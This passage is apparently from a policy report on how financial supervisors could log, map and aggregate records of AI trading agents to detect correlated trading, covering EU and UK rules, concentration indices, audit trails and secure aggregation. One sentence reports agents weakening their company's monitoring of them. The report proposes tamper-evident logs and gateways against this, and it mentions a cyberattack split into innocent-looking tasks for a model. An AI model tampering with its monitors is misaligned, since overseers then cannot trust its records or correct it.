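The study is a less certain guide to trading agents, because it covers banks rather than fund managers, and generative models of all kinds rather than agents alone. A bank may see little reason to log a tool that summarises documents, yet keep careful records of one that can place orders. But a complete record of prompts and outputs would lack several fields in the specification, such as the outcome of an order, so even the specialist lender might not meet the standard.

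A supervisor could still use logs that banks keep for later investigation to reconstruct the sales at 14:00, without continuous surveillance. Reed and colleagues are sceptical of relying on this, because they think oversight after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. Their objection is strongest where the harm takes minutes, as it did for the forty managers. It is weaker against using old logs to find a dependence that could cause trouble in future.

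Records of human approval also look weak. In the same study, only one in five banks used tools to formally monitor whether human checks on generative AI work, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. The largest banks did better, as four of the six global systemically important banks that answered tracked measures such as how often reviewers catch errors or escalate a case.

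Some large banks are investing in better controls. WatersTechnology also reports that Citi received 33 US patents in a single year on how it tests, routes, monitors and shuts down AI agents. These patents describe designs that may be well ahead of the controls Citi runs today.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets out logging duties in three articles, which apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a consumer's credit, and AI in the safety components of regulated products.

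Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. A firm could therefore comply without logging the model version or a fingerprint of the prompt.

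Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. In the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. For the forty managers, the provider would usually be the software vendor, not the company that trained the model. Article 26 sets the same minimum for firms that use the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

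Both retention duties cover only logs that the party controls. If the vendor stores the logs on its own servers, the asset manager may have no logs to keep. A supervisor that regulates the manager but not the vendor would then struggle to obtain them.

None of these duties applies as of December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

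The delay makes little difference to the forty managers, because the Act does not class trading agents as high-risk. Annex III lists two high-risk uses in finance: assessing consumers' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The European Parliament's resolution *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (November 2025) confirms this. The credit category is unlikely to cover trading, because it concerns people's access to essential services. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines of May 2026 give stock trading as an example of a financial service that is not essential.

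In its resolution, the Parliament warns that a concentrated market for AI investment advice may lead to herd behaviour driven by similar models, and urges supervisors to monitor the risk. But it also says that existing financial law is mainly sufficient and that more legislation would add complexity. Supervisors therefore gain no new right to the records that would show what causes herding. The Parliament does note that the Commission can reassess the list of high-risk uses.

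Trading agents must obey existing market law. Eurofi's *AI Act key measures and implications for financial services* (2024) notes that AI trading algorithms remain subject to MiFID II and MiFIR, the EU's main rules for securities markets, and to EU market abuse rules. Under these rules, investment firms have good records of orders and trades, which they must keep for five years. Some of the rules may not apply to a fund manager that trades through a broker, but they do apply to the broker. The records show who traded what and when, but not the model version, the prompt or the documents the model read.

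Outside finance, the AI Act will cover the hiring case from the previous section, since Annex III includes systems that screen job applicants. From December 2027, employers will have to keep these systems' logs for six months. But without a common list of fields, an authority may be unable to tell whether several employers rejected the same person because they used the same model.

### Technical standards for agent logs

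Technical standards could supply the missing list of fields. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The amending law gives this delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

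Software developers have made more progress. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes naming conventions for the data that programs record when they call a language model. The conventions have separate names for the model requested and the model that produced the response, as the specification requires. By default, programs that follow these conventions do not record the text of prompts and responses, because it may be sensitive. Firms could add fingerprints of the text without storing the text itself in the same log.

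A supervisor could adopt the existing field names instead of inventing a format, and add the fields needed to compare firms' logs, such as the vendor's template, the outcome of the order and the human approval. It would have to make the added fields mandatory, because an individual firm gains little from making its logs comparable with its competitors'.

### Whether a supervisor can trust the records

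The sample record leaves out the model's explanation of its decision. Firms may want to keep it, but a supervisor should not treat it as evidence of what caused the sale. A language model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning, but Reed and colleagues warn that this account has "no necessary connection with the truth". Comparing thirty-three such explanations would therefore not establish whether the agents sold for the same reason or decided independently.

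Supervisors can still use explanations as leads to test. Anand and colleagues' simulated investors, for example, did follow the cut-off rule they described. If several bond agents cite the same phrase in the central bank's statement, a supervisor can replay their decisions without the phrase and see whether they still sell.

The log may also be wrong because a firm altered it after a loss or because the agent interfered with it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

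Tamper-evident storage makes later changes visible. Each record receives a code computed from its own contents and the code of the record before it:

code of record n = H(code of record n − 1, contents of record n)

Here H is the same kind of function that produces fingerprints. If someone changed record 4,031 from a sale of €60 million to one of €6 million, its code would change, and so would the code of every later record. The firm could try to hide the change by recalculating those codes. To make this detectable, it sends the latest code to an outside party regularly, perhaps every minute. The outside party learns nothing about the trades, but if the firm later changes an earlier record, the recalculated code will not match the one it sent.

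This method protects a record only after the firm has written it. It doesn't prevent false entries or ensure that every decision is logged. For that, the recorder has to be separate from the agent. A firm can route every model call and order through a gateway, a program that keeps its own record and that the agent has no permission to change or switch off. This protects the log from the agent but not from the firm, which controls the gateway.

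A supervisor can check a firm's log against other parties' records. Model providers usually charge by use, so they have a reason to count requests accurately even if they do not keep the text. If the provider billed the firm for 412 requests in a day and the firm's log contains 409, the firm has to explain the missing three. The supervisor can also compare the orders in the log with the trading venue's records. Some entries, such as whether a person really reviewed a sale before approving it, have no outside record to compare with, so the supervisor still has to rely on the firm for those.

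## Finding out which firms depend on which model version and cloud

A supervisor can find out which firms' agents depend on the same model and cloud platform largely by asking the firms and their vendors. This is the easiest part of detecting correlated behaviour, because it needs no trading records and firms change suppliers far less often than they trade. The maps supervisors can draw today are incomplete because they rely mostly on surveys and lists of contracts, which rarely identify a model version. As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had brought a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic under direct financial oversight.

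The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) supports this ranking of difficulty. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found that its members had made more progress in monitoring dependence on outside AI suppliers than in monitoring any other AI-related vulnerability. Few members collected any data on whether AI was making markets move together.

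A dependency map shows which agents might act alike, but not whether they do. Agents running on the same model can act differently, and in the trading test by Ross and colleagues, a shared provider did not significantly predict correlation. A supervisor can use the map to choose which firms' logs to compare and to identify the firms a faulty model version would affect.

### From the firm to the cloud in four steps

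The supervisor first asks each firm to list its agents by function, such as trading bonds or approving payments, and to mark the critical ones. The Financial Stability Board calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. This definition works well for outages but less well for correlated decisions, because an agent can be unimportant to every firm that runs it and still matter to the market. None of the forty bond managers would have failed if its agent had stopped for a day, but their combined sales sharply lowered the price. The list should therefore include any function in which many firms' agents act in the same market, however small each agent is.

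Next, the supervisor traces each agent through its vendor to the model and the cloud platform. A firm knows its vendor but may not know the vendor's suppliers, which regulators call "nth parties", so the supervisor may have to ask the vendor. The answer should cover any other models the agent consults and any backup model. If twenty vendors chose the same backup, an outage at one provider could move many agents onto a single model during a crisis.

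The third step is to record each agent's exact model version and when the agent started and stopped using it. Without the dates, a supervisor investigating a price fall in March could see only which versions firms were using when they last filled in a form.

Finally, the supervisor calculates how concentrated each layer is. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

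Here s₁ is the share of firms that use the first supplier, s₂ the share that use the second, and so on. The index is 1 if every firm uses the same supplier and close to 0 if the firms are spread across many small suppliers.

### Forty banks, twelve vendors and three models

Suppose forty banks each run an agent that decides where to lend the bank's spare cash overnight. Together they name twelve vendors. Four of the vendors serve four banks each and the other eight serve three each, so no vendor serves more than a tenth of the banks.

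The vendors then disclose their suppliers. Seven vendors, which serve 24 banks in total, use Model A. Four vendors serving a total of 12 banks use Model B, and one vendor serving four banks uses Model C. Model A runs on Cloud X and Model C on Cloud Y, while two of the Model B vendors use Cloud X and the other two use Cloud Y. Two of the Model A vendors have kept the June version, and the other five have moved to the September version.

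| Layer | How the forty banks divide | Concentration index | Number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Four vendors with 4 banks each, eight with 3 each | 0.085 | 11.8 |
| Model | A: 24, B: 12, C: 4 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Model version | A (September): 18, A (June): 6, B: 12, C: 4 | 0.325 | 3.1 |
| Cloud | X: 30, Y: 10 | 0.625 | 1.6 |

For the models, the calculation is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The market looks varied by vendor, which is all a bank can see, but it is concentrated by model. If a bank tried to reduce its dependence by switching from a vendor that uses Model A to another vendor picked at random, it would have a six in eleven chance of still depending on Model A.

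The model and cloud figures measure different risks, so averaging them would be a mistake. If Cloud X failed, thirty agents would stop lending. A flaw in the September version of Model A would leave all the agents running, but eighteen might refuse to lend to the same healthy borrower.

The version figure is also the least stable. When the provider retires the June version, the remaining six banks will move to the September one, and the version index will rise from 0.325 to 0.46 even though no bank will have changed its vendor or signed a new contract.

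Counting banks can mislead if they differ in size. Suppose the four banks on Model C are large and lend half of all the cash, while Model A's banks lend 30 per cent and Model B's 20 per cent. Weighting by cash lent lowers the model index to 0.38, which suggests less concentration, but Model C, which looked negligible by number of banks, now matters most. A supervisor should look at the shares behind the index, weighted both by number of banks and by cash lent.

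If two of Model A's vendors and one of Model B's, each with three banks, refused to name their model, the supervisor could only calculate a range for the index. It would run from 0.28, if each of the three vendors used a model that no other vendor used, to 0.52, if all nine banks used Model A. The lower figure suggests a fairly varied market and the higher one a market dominated by a single model, so the supervisor would have good reason to press the three vendors for an answer. Neither figure shows whether a high index predicts losses.

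### How firms can share a version without knowing it

The example assumes that each vendor can name one model and one version. In practice, several common arrangements make this difficult.

Survey answers may mislead because the version behind a product name can change. If one bank answers in August and another in October, both may write "Model A" but mean different versions. A provider can also move customers to a new version gradually, so two banks using "Model A" at the same time may get different versions.

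The AI Consortium is a forum in which UK regulators discuss AI with banks, technology companies and academics. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed in February 2026 how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. They identified this dependence as a potential source of correlated risk. A working group within the forum was also examining firms' limited view of model design, performance changes and update schedules. These are members' opinions rather than measurements or Bank policy, but the members include both customers and suppliers, with people from large banks, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

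Some vendors route requests between models, for instance by sending simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. For these vendors, the map needs to include the routing rule as well as the list of models. Suppose several vendors use different cheap models but all send hard questions to Model A. Their agents would be fairly independent on a quiet day, but they could all depend on Model A after a startling central bank statement, when correlated mistakes would do the most damage.

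Fine-tuning, in which a firm trains a model further on its own data, creates another gap because the result usually gets a new name. The Financial Stability Board reports that some firms classify a supplier's model that they have modified as "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". A survey could therefore list one bank as a customer of an outside provider and another as an independent developer, even though both started from the same model. The map should record the original model and note that the firm modified it, since the extra training may have made the two banks' copies behave differently.

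Developers of open-weight models publish the learned parameters, so a firm can download a model and run it on its own computers. This makes the firm less dependent on a provider and a cloud, and no one else can update its copy. But forty firms could download the same file and be exposed to the same flaw. A register of contracts may not show that they use the same model because, as the Financial Stability Board notes, firms often use pre-trained models without any formal contract with the developer. If a firm cooperates, it can easily identify the version by computing a fingerprint of the file, as it would for a prompt, although even compressing the file to save memory changes the fingerprint.

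The hardest relationship to trace is distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training models from Alibaba and Meta on text from its own R1 model. A bank that ran one of them might reasonably name either DeepSeek or the developer of the original model as the source. DeepSeek disclosed what it had done, but a developer that trained on a rival's output without permission would have good reason not to. A supervisor would then have to look for the link by comparing the models' behaviour.

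Agents may share other components. Members of the Bank of England's forum noted that failures can be correlated between firms even where the models differ, partly because attackers can use a shared dependency to attack several firms. Many AI products also rely on the same free software libraries. If all twelve vendors in the example used one library to extract text from news reports, a bug in it could mislead agents on all three models.

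Outages help to check the map. If Model A is unavailable for an hour, the agents listed under it should record errors or switch to their backups, and the others should keep working. If an agent listed under Model B fails at the same time, it probably depends on Model A somewhere in its chain.

### What supervisors collect now

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on AI use, usually through surveys of financial firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none more often. If a provider replaced its model every three months, even an annual survey would miss three versions out of four.

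The surveys have other weaknesses. Most reporting is voluntary, and firms that choose to answer may differ from those that do not. Authorities define AI differently. They generally survey financial firms rather than AI suppliers, which know more about the lower layers. A few ask which AI applications are critical, but they tend to rely on each firm's own assessment. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth whether firms could replace an AI service.

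For AI-driven market correlation, the FSB concluded that no direct indicators were available, such as stress test results or a measure of how AI models interact. It proposed three kinds of proxy:

- the number of firms using each popular pre-trained model or source of training data, along with model features such as design and objective;
- statistical links between AI adoption for a particular use and the volatility or correlation of asset prices;
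- information on how much autonomy AI models have in key markets.

The first is a simple dependency map, which the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests using to identify firms whose behaviour might be correlated. The second uses market data, but prices can move together for many reasons. One study cited by the FSB partly avoids this problem by looking at service outages. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in 2024 that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough traders relied on ChatGPT to affect the market, but it does not identify those traders or show that they traded alike.

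The FSB lists further indicators for dependence on suppliers. Authorities could measure concentration by counting the critical AI services that depend on one provider or on several closely connected ones. They could judge whether firms could replace a service by estimating the time and cost of switching. They could judge the service's importance to the whole system by adding up the assets of the firms whose critical operations use outside AI. These indicators mainly concern supplier failure. None includes the model version or the date of its last change, which a supervisor would need to trace a shared mistake.

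UK surveys, which the FSB counts among the richest public sources, still fall far short of showing which firms depend on which model version and cloud. In 2024, the three most-named model providers accounted for 44 per cent of all the providers that firms named, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of those named. A top-three share only sets limits on the concentration index. At 44 per cent, the index could range from 0.06, if the three had equal shares and the rest were tiny, to 0.19, if one of the three had nearly all of that share. The figures also cover every use of AI, so concentration among trading agents could be much higher.

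A newer survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, found outside suppliers' AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, meaning the ones that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This does not show a rise from the 16 per cent or so reported in the 2024 survey, because that figure was the share of third-party AI uses that firms rated as highly material, not the share of highly material systems that use third-party AI.

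A better survey can be short. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple. For each agent, a supervisor could ask for its function, its vendor, the model version that answered its latest request, the cloud platform and the date of the last change. Firms could update the answers automatically from their logs.

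### Registers and powers over suppliers

The EU already requires financial firms to record some of these dependencies. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, firms must keep registers of their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical.

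A supervisor can use a register of contracts to identify a bank's vendors and any subcontractors the bank reports. The register is less useful for identifying model versions, because a provider can replace a model without changing the contract. The first registers described firms' contracts as of 31 March 2025, according to Risk Ledger's *DORA third party suppliers guide*, so they cannot show which version an agent was using on another date. Subcontracting is among the topics European supervisors plan to address next, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

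On 18 November 2025 the three authorities designated 19 critical suppliers, including large cloud platforms, data centres, network companies and providers of specialist financial technology (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). A lead overseer can request information from these suppliers, investigate and inspect them, and issue recommendations. The law also allows financial penalties in some circumstances.

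Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Until then, supervisors have to work mainly through the developers' customers. For example, a 2026 supervisory statement on the risks of advanced AI models sets expectations for financial firms but creates no new legal duties for model providers, according to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026).

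In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. Regulators began overseeing the first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

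None of the nine designated companies is a specialist model developer, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models. Their designation does not necessarily bring those models under oversight, because the UK regime covers only specific services that are important to the whole financial system. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had acted on the cloud part of that recommendation.

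The second group does extend oversight to other layers of the map. BlackRock sells Aladdin, an investment management platform, to other financial institutions, and Bloomberg supplies news and prices to much of the industry. If the regime covers these services, UK regulators can now question a company that provides trading software to many firms and one that supplies inputs to many agents.

UK regulators can set rules for designated suppliers and gather information from them. The suppliers must submit annual self-assessments, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). They must also run scenario tests and report incidents, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. These rules aim to keep services running, so a model might give twenty-four banks the same bad advice without causing a reportable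 incident.

If either regime designated a model provider, its overseer could ask when each version came into use, when the provider planned to retire it and which vendors were using it. The answers would supply dates that firms often do not know. The provider might still be unable to name the banks that ultimately use the model, because its customers are the vendors, or a cloud platform that resells the model. The overseer would have to match the provider's list of vendors with the firms' registers, and some of those firms would be in other countries. The EU authorities and UK regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, which gives them a basis for matching records between the EU and the UK.

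## Combining records from competing firms

A supervisor could combine competing firms' records in three ways: collect the logs in one database, send questions to logs that stay at each firm, or have the firms compute totals that hide each firm's own figures. Totals are the most private option and could show that agents are acting together, but not which model version or prompt led to the trades. To find that out, a supervisor needs the logs themselves or precise answers drawn from them. The main precedent for a central database, the US Consolidated Audit Trail, took 14 years to complete and has cost far more to run than planned.

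| Design | What it can detect | What it exposes | Cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central store of logs | Any pattern in the recorded fields, including unexpected ones | All firms' strategies, and perhaps clients' data, in one place | High: reporting, storage and security | A regulator or lawmaker has to impose it; firms can sue |
| Queries to logs kept at firms | Patterns the supervisor thinks to ask about, including by model version or prompt | Each firm's answers to the supervisor, and the supervisor's suspicions to the firms | Moderate: every firm needs the same log format and query software | Existing powers over the firms may be enough; a vendor that stores the logs must cooperate |
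| Secure aggregation | Whether agents move together overall | Only the total, unless participants collude | Low for computing, higher for setting up and coordinating | Every firm has to take part, by choice or under a rule |

### The Flash Crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The country's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their full account almost five months later, on 30 September. No single database covered all the orders. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes assembling an audit trail from the sources then available as cumbersome, slow and prone to error.

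The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail twenty days after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024. Exchanges and brokers now report when each order originated and how they routed, changed, cancelled or executed it. The system's operator links these reports into a history of each order.

A similar database for agents would let a supervisor search for patterns nobody had anticipated. A supervisor could not use the existing one to explain the forty managers' sales, because it covers shares and listed options but not government bonds, and records orders rather than the models that produced them. It is also too slow to give a warning during a crash. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade. Regulators receive raw data by the second day and corrected, linked data by the sixth.

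The SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, and even after cuts the 2026 budget is about $156 million. One reason is that the system received 154 trillion records in 2024, while the plan allowed for 14.6 trillion a year.

A store of agents' logs could be much smaller. If each of the forty bond agents made 400 model requests a day, together they would produce about four million records in a year of 250 trading days. Storing those would cost little, although agents serving millions of retail clients would produce far more. Inconsistent formats could be a bigger problem. The US system accepts several formats and has to convert them, which the SEC's staff say makes the data harder to process and interpret.

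Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The original plan required customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC waived these in 2020, waived US customers' names, addresses and birth years in 2025, and in January 2026 allowed the exchanges to delete the personal information they still held. Each customer now has a code instead. Regulators can use it to follow one customer's trading across brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. A database of agents could use codes in the same way, but prompts would be harder to disguise than names, because the holdings and limits in them may be enough to identify a fund.

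The system's finances and legal basis are also in dispute. A federal appeals court threw out its funding arrangement in July 2025, and industry groups challenged the replacement in March 2026. Another lawsuit contests the SEC's power to require the database at all. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities industry association SIFMA, complains of privacy risks, insular decision-making and large cost overruns. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, operates the database through a subsidiary and calls its role essential (FINRA, 2026).

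In April 2026 the SEC asked whether to replace the database with a different audit trail, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that in November the SEC proposed keeping the database, taking control of it from 29 exchanges and associations, and funding it from the federal budget. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. The SEC's chairman, Atkins, had said in August that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

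These disputes are mostly about who pays for the database, who governs it and whose names it holds. A central store of agent logs would raise the same questions. It would also contain the reasoning behind trades, which firms have more reason to protect than the trades themselves.

### Questions to logs that stay at the firms

US regulators also use an older method, in which brokers send them the records that match a request. It began with paper forms known as "blue sheets" and became electronic in the late 1980s. It covers only executed trades, so regulators cannot use it to find cancelled orders.

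A supervisor could learn more from agents' logs. After the bond sales, it might ask each manager how many agents tried to sell ten-year government bonds between 14:00 and 14:06, which model version each agent used, and what fingerprint the vendor's template had. If every log used the same field names, software at each firm could answer within minutes. The supervisor could then compare versions and templates across the forty managers without the prompts or the funds' other trades leaving the firms.

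The SEC has warned that regulators may be unable to link records from different sources if the sources don't share a detailed enough key field. For agents, the provider's request number and the venue's order number would serve as keys.

Under this design, a supervisor finds only what it asks about. If every question concerned model versions, the answers would not reveal that the cause was a faulty valuation service. Firms also learn from the questions what the supervisor suspects, and a firm might sell early if it inferred that others were about to. Because the firms under examination supply the answers, the supervisor would still have to check some of them against records from venues and providers.

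### A total that hides each firm's figure

With secure aggregation, a supervisor sees only the sum of the firms' figures. Suppose five bond managers report their net sales. A sold €60 million, B €45 million, D €80 million and E €35 million, while C bought €20 million, which counts as −20. The supervisor would see only the total of €200 million.

1. Each pair of firms privately agrees on a random number. The ten numbers are 7 for A and B, 31 for A and C, 12 for A and D, 50 for A and E, 24 for B and C, 9 for B and D, 40 for B and E, 18 for C and D, 5 for C and E, and 27 for D and E.
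2. In each pair, the firm that comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its sales and the other subtracts it. B, for example, subtracts 7 and adds 24, 9 and 40, a net change of 66.
3. Each firm sends the supervisor only the result.
4. The supervisor adds up the five results. Every random number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel out.

| Firm | Net sales | Effect of its random numbers | Figure it sends |
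|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +100 | 160 |
| B | 45 | +66 | 111 |
| C | −20 | −32 | −52 |
| D | 80 | −12 | 68 |
| E | 35 | −122 | −87 |
| Total | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Real systems draw the random numbers from a very large range, so the figure a firm sends reveals nothing about its sales. If E lost its connection before step 3, the other four figures would add up to 287, although those firms sold only 165. Practical protocols therefore let the remaining firms recover the missing numbers.

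The method does not protect a firm if all the others collude. A, B, C and D could add up their own sales to get 165, subtract that from the published total of 200 and learn that E had sold 35. A supervisor could also work out E's sales by requesting one total with E and another without it. Differential privacy protects against such comparisons by adding a measured amount of random noise to each total.

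Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, combines the two methods in a protocol for platforms whose agents manage money for many clients. Each platform divides each client's net trade by its usual size, cuts off extreme values and adds up the results. Secure aggregation combines the platforms' sums, and the supervisor receives one noisy total a day. It can then estimate the effective number of decision-makers:

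effective number = N² / average of S²

The effective number of clients is N² divided by the average of S², where N is the number of clients and S is the day's total before noise. If five clients always trade alike, each contributing +1 or −1, S is always 5 or −5, so the effective number is 25/25 = 1. If the five traded independently, the average of S² would be 5 and the effective number would be 25/5 = 5. The supervisor corrects for the noise by subtracting its known variance from the average of the squared noisy totals.

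The noise has to be large enough to hide one client's largest possible contribution, which does not depend on how many clients there are. The total does grow with the number of clients. If the average correlation between two clients' trades is r, its typical size is

√(N + N(N − 1)r)

For a correlation of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 50, this gives:

| Clients | Typical size of the total | Noise as a share of the total |
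|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 5,478 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 547,723 | 0.009% |

Kohli tested the protocol on simulated trading, with enough noise to protect each client across 1,260 daily totals, or about five years. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the median error in the effective number was 0.2 per cent, and with ten million clients it was 0.002 per cent. These figures appear to measure only the error that the noise adds. Even without noise, Kohli's formula gives a standard error of about 4 per cent for 1,260 days, because a limited number of days can be unrepresentative. A longer record would therefore improve a supervisor's estimate more than weaker privacy would.

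The noise does more harm when a supervisor has to act on a single day's total. Kohli also simulated a rule that limited agents' trading once their combined trades passed a threshold. With exact totals, the rule achieved a 41 per cent reduction in a measure of the worst five-day price falls caused by agents. Noisy totals worked equally well with ten million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was only 24 per cent, and the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23 per cent of days.

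The results also do not carry over to a small group of firms. Kohli's noise can hide one client's trading but not a whole platform's. If the forty bond managers each counted as one client in the example above, the total's typical size would be about 23, less than half the noise. The managers would have to rely on secure aggregation alone, with strict limits on which totals the supervisor could request. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the simulated platforms always report correctly.

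### What a total cannot show

If half the agents ran on a model that always bought when the other half's model sold, their trades would cancel out. The total would stay near zero, and the formula would give a huge number of independent decision-makers when there were only two. Kohli's platforms could also submit sums for individual assets, but these would still cancel out if the two groups traded the same asset in opposite directions.

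The supervisor also can't tell from a total which prompt or model version produced a trade. Firms could submit a separate total for each version, and the supervisor could compare them. But if only one firm used a version, the total for that version would reveal the firm's trades. Each further split, for example by vendor or prompt template, makes the groups smaller and requires the supervisor to guess the relevant category in advance.

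Secure aggregation also makes false reports harder to find. If E reported sales of 3 instead of 35, the total would be 168 and the supervisor would have no individual figure to compare with E's orders. The supervisor could therefore use frequent totals to spot possible problems, then follow up with queries and a few complete records. The same totals of money flowing in and out can be used to calculate Kohli's fragility index, which is intended to warn of market-wide falls.

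### Adding the model version to European order records

Since January 2018, EU order records have had to include codes for the algorithms that decide on trades and those that execute them. Each firm must use its codes consistently, so a supervisor can follow an algorithm from one venue to another. But two firms that bought the same product will give it different codes, so a supervisor cannot use the codes to trace it across firms.

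One way to connect the codes would be to add the model version to every order. This would require an official list of version names, and the field would have to hold several names, since an agent may consult more than one model. A simpler option is for each firm to file a table showing which model versions each algorithm code used and when. Order formats could then stay as they are. The table would be less precise for agents that switch between models during the day, so the supervisor would still need the log to find out which model answered a particular request.

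Either change would help more with trading firms than with the forty managers, because a fund manager often sends its orders through a broker, whose records need not identify the manager's algorithm. When an agent decides not to trade, there is no order to record.

### Legal obstacles

An agent's instructions and a fund's investment policy may be trade secrets. EU trade secrets law does not prevent authorities from obtaining them where another law requires disclosure, so the larger obstacle is that no law yet requires firms to hand over a full set of model records. Firms also have good reason to fear leaks, since hackers broke into the SEC's filing system in 2016 and stole companies' results before publication.

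Logs from agents that manage people's savings may contain names, balances and private conversations, so personal data is a bigger problem for them than for bond funds. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for collecting such data and limits collection to what is necessary. Replacing names with codes may not take the records outside the law if someone can still link them to a person.

Competition law matters most if firms pool their records themselves. Competitors that tell each other how they plan to trade may break the law even if they never agree to act alike. Reporting to a supervisor under a legal duty is much safer, provided the supervisor does not pass the information on too soon. Even a total can reveal a rival's position. If two firms do most of the trading in a bond, each can subtract its own sales from the total to estimate the other's. A published warning that agents are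 selling could also become another common signal to sell.

Model providers may be in another country and outside the supervisor's powers. In the EU, DORA requires contracts for critical or important services to give supervisors rights of access and audit. But the bond managers' contracts are with software vendors, so the vendors would have to obtain matching rights from the model providers.

### What model providers could see

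A provider can observe many customers without asking any of them for a log. In the example, the dominant provider serves 28 of the 40 managers. At 14:00 it could see the same central bank statement arrive in requests from all 28 and compare its model's answers. It would also know which model version produced each answer, which is the hardest detail to obtain from trading data.

Providers can already connect requests that look harmless individually. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack in which a state-linked group had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude, Anthropic's model. Correlated trading is harder to detect in one respect, because the bond managers' requests break no rule, while the attacker's requests serve a single purpose that the provider already forbids.

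The provider also has an incomplete view. It cannot see the seven sales by agents running on other companies' models, or tell which answers led to orders. If the vendor sends every request through one account, the provider may not know how many managers there are. When firms use a model through a cloud platform, the model's developer may not receive the prompts.

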